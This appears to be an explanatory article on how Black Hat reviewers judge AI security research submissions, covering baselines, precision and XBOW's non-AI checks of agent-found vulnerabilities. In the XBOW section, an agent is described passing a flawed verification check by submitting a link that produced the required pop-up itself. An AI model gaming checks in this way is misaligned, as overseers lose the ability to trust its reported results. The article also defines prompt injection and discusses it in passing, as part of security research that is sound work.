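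A comparison needs a sensible baseline, meaning the existing method that the new one would replace. Hamiel does not rule out work on a problem that others have already solved, but he expects the submitter to justify it with examples and clear criteria for success and failure.

Hamiel's standard for reproducibility is looser than a scientist's. Attendees need enough detail to avoid "starting from scratch", but they do not have to obtain identical numbers. A researcher can meet this standard without releasing a tool, for example by explaining which techniques to use and why. But if confidentiality or intellectual property prevents researchers from sharing enough, Hamiel advises them to reconsider submitting, because the talk will look like a sales pitch. This is an obstacle for companies whose results depend on private models or customer data.

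Hamiel calls content "actionable" if attendees can apply it. He asks submitters what they expect attendees to do after the talk and how attendees will apply what they learned. A talk suits the track if attendees could adapt its approach to their own systems, but not if they would have to read the paper, spend months on research and publish slightly better results. The subject can be narrow. Hamiel's example is Sylvain Pelissier's talk on breaking a product's "AES-1024 Military Grade Encryption", which taught an approach people could use on other products.

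A failed experiment can also be acceptable if it teaches something and gives others a direction to follow, although Hamiel warns that this is "very situational". Mackenzie Jackson gave a talk of roughly this kind at BSidesLV in 2025. According to Semgrep, Jackson had tried using an LLM to find malicious packages in open-source software, but it did worse than traditional scanners. The scanners produced more false alarms than the team could check, so the solution was to run them first and have the LLM rate their findings, so that people saw only the most likely ones.

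Simple overviews rarely succeed. Hamiel makes an exception for extremely new topics, but otherwise suggests a regional event or a blog post.

In a July 2025 interview with The AI Summit, Hamiel described Black Hat events as "very applied and practical" and said there was a lot of confusion about where AI tools work and where they don't. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* reported that he and his colleague Nils Amiet gave a talk that August on the security risks of AI coding assistants. Hamiel told The AI Summit that almost none of their attacks in the related Summit session used prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that tricks it into following an attacker's instructions. They relied on older kinds of vulnerability. His work suggests that AI security research can be worthwhile without a new AI technique if it reveals something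 about systems people are adopting.

### Why a count of bugs is not enough

An invented example shows why Hamiel asks for success criteria and a comparison. Suppose a program has 10,000 locations where a bug could be, and 20 of them contain bugs. An LLM tool finds 18 of the 20 but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,980 locations, which is 499 false alarms. A conventional scanner finds only 12 bugs, with 50 false alarms.

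| Tool | Real bugs found | False alarms | Total findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM tool | 18 of 20 | 499 | 517 | 3.5% |
| Conventional scanner | 12 of 20 | 50 | 62 | 19% |

Precision is the share of a tool's findings that are real. For the LLM tool, that is 18 out of 517. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each finding, the LLM tool creates about 129 hours of work and the scanner about 16. A proposal with only the bug counts, 18 for the LLM tool and 12 for the scanner, would be accurate but would omit this checking time.

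Overall accuracy would be just as misleading. The LLM tool is right about 95% of the locations, but a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 99.8%.

Whether the scanner is the better choice depends on who is using it. A company that makes pacemakers might be willing to spend three extra weeks to find six more bugs, while a volunteer maintaining free software probably could not. Reviewers need both the number of real bugs found and the number of false alarms to judge who would benefit. They also need to know how the researcher established that there were 20 bugs. Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in most real software, so this kind of test requires code with known or planted bugs.

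### Checking an AI's findings automatically

Vulnerabilities are rare, so even a tool that is usually right can produce mostly false reports. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, which builds AI agents that look for vulnerabilities, explained this problem in an August 2025 Briefing, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) used the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test detects 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,999 healthy people, so only about 1% of those who test positive are ill.

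Letting an agent confirm its own findings did not solve this. In one case, an agent read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's because of a quoting mistake in its command.

XBOW required the agent to provide evidence and checked that evidence with code that uses no AI. In some tests, the team hid a long random string where no attacker should have been able to reach it. If the agent could produce the string, it had found a way in. Other checks didn't require the team to prepare the target. For example, if an agent claimed it could insert its own commands into a database query, it had to supply one web request that made the database pause for one second and another that made it pause for five. The checking program then sent both requests itself and measured the difference in response time.

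The checks also had flaws. One program opened a web link and treated a pop-up message as proof that an attacker could run code in the target's web page. The team had forgotten to restrict the type of link, so an agent could pass by submitting one that created the pop-up itself, even if the target had no flaw.

The team tested web applications from Docker Hub, a public collection of packaged software, and reported 174 vulnerabilities. By the time of the talk, 22 had received CVE numbers, which identify publicly known flaws. About 650 more issues remained unreported.

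The talk meets most of Hamiel's tests. It explains the method, defines what counts as a real finding and describes checks that attendees could build. It is weaker on comparison, because the slides include no estimate of how many real bugs the checks rejected and no direct test against a conventional scanner. Dolan-Gavitt did explain that demanding stronger evidence removes false alarms but also makes the system miss more real bugs.

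The "zero" in the title is also too strong for some of the methods. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges in his slides that checks based on rules of thumb have "somewhat higher" false positives. Even a planted string cannot show whether access was intentional, and the software on many home storage devices, for example, deliberately lets users read any file. He concluded that, as of mid-2025, LLMs could not be trusted to check their own findings, but he thought this might change.

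Finding bugs that scanners miss is a worthwhile goal, as is reducing false alarms. Semgrep describes another 2025 Briefing, by researchers at Tencent, with this first goal. Scanners often rely on handwritten lists of the places where untrusted data enters a program and where it can do harm. The Tencent team used LLMs to find places missing from those lists. A proposal for that work would need to emphasise the additional bugs found and still report the false alarms.

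### What other reviewers look for

Giuliano, Krotofil and Zanero's 2024 guidance covers all Briefings, but two of its requirements matter particularly for AI. They ask for "proven results" and for new methods that researchers have tested or used in realistic environments. An agent that finds flaws in short practice programs may fail on a real router, so its success on those programs would be weak evidence that it works on real devices. They suggest supporting a claim with a white paper, even an unpublished one, or with CVE numbers. They also warn against titles that promise too much, because people who read a title about hacking satellites will expect to see satellites hacked.

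Bone prefers attack research that also proposes solutions, having told Black Hat that the industry has matured and needs "more than new 'ways to hack' systems". The preference is reasonable, but a complete solution may not exist. In 2025, Hamiel thought developers were unlikely to fix all the vulnerabilities in AI systems within a few years. A researcher who finds a new way to manipulate an AI agent could still show how to limit the damage, for instance by restricting the data the agent can access.

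Shostack judges generative AI submissions to the Human Factors track by their originality, which rules out simple voice-cloning and deepfake ploys. He announced the expanded description for the 2024 event, although in a 2026 post he dated the change to the previous year. The exclusion makes sense even though such ploys can work, because this audience would learn little from a demonstration that an employee fell for a cloned voice. A study of why some employees became suspicious might teach it much more.

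In recommending talks for 2026, board member Price praised Vangelis Stykas for presenting "hard empirical data" on attacks against software developers instead of another warning about them. Stykas's team had examined more than 1,500 compromised computers and found working login credentials for over 175 organisations. Price also noted that Raphael Karger's team, which had broken into five of 20 security scanning services, was releasing a tool that attendees could use the same day. Both talks would do well on Hamiel's tests, although Price was recommending talks to attend, not explaining how the board had scored them.

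Another board member, Sherri Davidoff, gave advice on proposals in LMG Security's *Breaking Barriers Women in Cybersecurity Webinar*, speaking only from personal experience. The webinar's advice is to demonstrate real expertise and depth, since AI can help anyone write a polished abstract. One way to do that is to include the specific results that Hamiel asks for.

Board members also discuss each conference in a closing panel called the Locknote, but published accounts of these panels add little about research standards. According to IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* (2025), the panel in Las Vegas that year was optimistic about AI. Heather Adkins of Google and Jeff Moss agreed that AI would help defenders respond faster, though Adkins said people would take a while to trust it. Jason Haddix argued that AI's scale would help defenders more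 than attackers.

The Asia panel in 2025 may have been more relevant. Conference Intel's *Locknote*, a machine-written summary, mentions the board's expectations for submissions but does not explain them. Snyk's *Black Hat Asia 2025* (2025), a panellist's account, mentions supply-chain security and neglected human factors instead. There appears to be no detailed public account of the 2026 Las Vegas panel. Semgrep estimates that Black Hat takes about seven months to release most recordings publicly, so a video may not appear until early 2027.

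### Useful now or important later

Hamiel wrote that most content "needs to be useful for attendees immediately". There is a good case for this. The attendees he spoke to in 2023 overwhelmingly wanted something they could use, and a pass that included the Briefings cost between $2,495 and $3,399 in 2026, according to Semgrep. The board has only about a hundred slots to fill. Academic conferences and journals can publish research with no immediate use, but security teams have fewer places to learn methods they can apply the following week.

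Hamiel cites attacks on image-recognition systems as an example of research with little immediate use. An attacker might alter an image, or an object in front of a camera, so that the system fails to recognise it. Academics had worked hard on such attacks and on defences against them, but Hamiel wrote that industry "hasn't cared much" because the attacks did not affect most companies.

This standard depends on which systems companies use today, so early research on a threat may look irrelevant until the technology spreads. By then, attackers may be using the same methods. Black Hat wrote in its June 2026 announcement that peer review helps attendees receive "advance intelligence on threats before they become widespread", which a board would struggle to provide if it insisted on immediate use.

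The board does accept some of this work. One of the 2026 Briefings that Price recommended was Bill Swearingen's research on fabric patterns that disrupt facial recognition. Swearingen created the patterns with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the most successful ones. Price wrote that the patterns worked against the same types of model that run inside commercial surveillance products, and that Swearingen planned to defeat ten models on stage. Testing fabric patterns against these types of model is much closer to real use than altering image files in a laboratory, though it doesn't test the products themselves.

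Hamiel could cite Swearingen's talk as evidence that the subject became suitable for Black Hat once someone had a practical demonstration. A critic could reply that such demonstrations often build on years of research that would have failed the same test.

Although Hamiel uses the word "immediately", his definition of "actionable" also includes "a glimpse of something that attendees need to prepare for". He acknowledges that Black Hat has accepted some more theoretical work. He also tells academics who are unsure whether their work fits to "err on the side of submitting", since research that does not quite suit an academic conference may be perfect for practitioners.

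That advice stops researchers from ruling themselves out, but reviewers still have to judge threats that hardly anyone faces yet by guessing which early findings will matter. A submitter can make that easier by explaining which systems the threat would affect if companies adopted them, and what defenders could do before then.
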